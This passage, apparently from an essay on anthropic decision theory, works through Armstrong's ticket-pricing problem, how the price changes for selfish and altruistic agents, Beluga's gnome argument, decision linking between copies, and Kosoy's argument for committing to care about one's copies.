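so they buy below $2/3, or about 67 cents. For people who value the average gain, it is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

so they buy below 50 cents. At 60 cents, the first policy has an expected gain of 10 cents in total, but an expected loss of 10 cents on average. The two groups therefore choose differently without disagreeing about the coin. Agents who only want paperclips pay up to $2/3 as well, because on tails both of them spend their winnings on paperclips.

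How much people who value the average should pay also depends on whom they include in it. If they care about *n* other people who already exist, they should buy at any price below 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*) dollars. This limit is 50 cents if there are no others, about 64 cents if there are eight, and close to $2/3 if there are very many.

### The selfish price

Armstrong thinks selfishness is much harder to define than altruism. Even a selfish person has to care about her own near future, or she would have no reason to choose anything. So she needs a rule for who counts as her, and different rules lead to different prices.

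Call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose each is equally likely to be the one created on heads. If Sleeping Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she does the same when both exist, but if only Snow White exists, she cares about Snow White, who has an identical mind. Buying at a price of *x* is then worth the following to Sleeping Beauty:

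| Case | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The physically selfish Sleeping Beauty expects to gain ½ − ¾*x* from buying at price *x*, so she buys at any price below $2/3. The psychologically selfish one expects to gain ½ − *x*, so she buys only below $1/2. The two differ only over the history in which Sleeping Beauty never exists.

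Armstrong originally argued that all selfish people should pay up to 50 cents, because their payoffs match those of people who value the average. The forum writer Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* and defended $2/3. Beluga imagines that each of two rooms contains a gnome before the coin toss. Each gnome adopts the goals of any person who appears in its room. There are four equally likely cases, since the coin can land either way and, on heads, the person can appear in either room. A person appears in a given gnome's room in three of the four cases, and in two of those three the coin landed tails. The gnome should therefore advise that person to pay up to $2/3, and Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to ignore this advice.

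Armstrong suspected that the gnomes changed the problem, because their number is the same on heads and tails. He compared them to a second person whom the machine always creates but whose ticket it cancels on heads. Adding this person would also raise the price to $2/3 for people who value the average. Beluga answered that the average was meant to include only humans, so gnomes shouldn't affect it.

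Armstrong gave another argument for 50 cents, treating a selfish person as an even mixture of someone who values the total and someone who hates her copy. The hater wants money for herself and wants her copy to have as little as possible. On tails, the two tickets cancel out for her, and on heads she loses *x*, so buying is worth −½*x* to her. Buying is worth 1 − 1.5*x* to the person who values the total. The average of the two is ½ − *x*, so the selfish person would pay up to 50 cents.

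But a commenter on Beluga's post worked out the case where the hater also welcomes Snow White's loss in a world where the hater doesn't exist. The hater's expected gain is then zero at any price, the mixture is worth ½ − ¾*x*, and the selfish price is $2/3. So this argument also depends on how the hater values a world without her.

The lower price can make her choices inconsistent when she learns who she is. Suppose she pays at most 50 cents while she doesn't know, but once she learns her name, she stops caring about the history in which only the other person exists. She would then pay up to about 67 cents, whichever name she learned. So before learning it, she would refuse a ticket at 60 cents even though she knew she would want it a moment later. Armstrong replied that someone like this doesn't have a fixed ranking of histories and is mixing up utility with probability. A psychologically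 selfish person with a fixed ranking would keep refusing. In a footnote to his paper, he says he doesn't consider selfishness a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

### Deciding for copies without caring about them

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty buys tickets at the same prices as someone who values the total, although she doesn't care about her copy, Snow White. Her expected gain is always half of theirs, so both become positive at the same price. We can't tell from her purchases whether she cares about Snow White.

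To decide for her copies, an agent only has to believe that their choices are linked to hers. Armstrong calls a restriction on two agents' joint choices a *linking*. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. For example, if two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe that they will choose alike, they both cooperate, so they do choose alike. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both to defect. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximizes her own utility, whatever her utility function is.

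Agents can link their decisions without being identical. In one of Armstrong's examples, two agents want money for a shared cause, and each has a 50% chance of liking the ticket's color enough to value the ticket at an extra five cents. They can still link their decisions when the ticket's price is below $2/3 or more than five cents above $2/3.

An agent who cares about her copy acts differently from one who doesn't when helping the copy brings her nothing in return. Suppose only one Anna can choose between taking $1 for herself and giving her copy $2, and she knows that she is the one choosing. She gives the $2 if she cares about her copy, but takes the $1 if she merely accepts the linking. If she instead chooses as she would have before the copying, she gives the $2 whether or not she cares about her copy. A selfish agent can accept the linking for her own sake, but choosing as she would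 have before the copying may require her to sacrifice money for someone she has turned out not to be.

Armstrong therefore needs an extra assumption for selfish agents. For agents with shared aims, he assumes that someone can commit her future selves to a policy. Selfish copies don't share her preferences, so he excludes them from this principle. For them, he assumes instead that agents should choose alike in any two situations with the same linked decisions and the same utilities. He acknowledges that a causal theorist could reject this assumption, and suggests treating it as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow.

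### Should she care about her copies?

Vanessa Kosoy, in reply to Dai's list of open problems, argued that it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is irrational. She compared this failure to a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and so abandon the plan to wait when day 30 comes. Kosoy sees both cases as disagreements between copies of a person. With hyperbolic discounting the copies exist at different times, and in the other case they exist at the same time. She thinks rational agents should resolve these disagreements by negotiating with themselves until they become one coherent agent.

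This is good advice for Anna before the copying, since committing to give raises her expected gain from $0.50 to $1. It is less convincing once she has woken up and knows she is the one with the choice. An impatient person who takes $100 today will herself miss out on the extra $10 tomorrow, but this Anna will never be the person who misses out on the $2. The people in the ticket problem could not have committed in advance, because they didn't exist before the coin toss.

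Another commenter proposed that an agent who doesn't know whether she is the original or a copy should act in the interests of the original. Doing so is still selfish in the everyday sense, and it would give a simulated agent a reason to pay in the Counterfactual Mugging. In Bomb, the original is the real person, so the proposal favors Left. If the original no longer exists, the agent could ask whom the original would have chosen as her successor. But the ticket problem has no original, because the machine creates both people at once.

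### Selfishness towards a named person

Ordinary selfishness doesn't require a pointer. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* observed that concern for one particular individual fits easily into a fixed ranking of histories. If Anna has no copies, her utility function can replace "me" with her name, her parents and her date of birth. It then ranks histories by how well they go for the woman who fits that description. If Anna is the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, she can follow UDT and pay the driver, because the policy of paying is best for that woman.

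If an experimenter copies Anna, the description can still pick out one of the two Annas, but it may lead to strange behavior. If it picks out the Anna in room 1, both Annas will want her to have the money, so the Anna in room 2 will act against her own interests to help the Anna in room 1.

A fixed description doesn't change UDT's answer in Bomb either. The description fits only the real woman, so even the simulation wants what is best for her. Left is the better policy for her by almost $100, even though she burns in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor has made a mistake.
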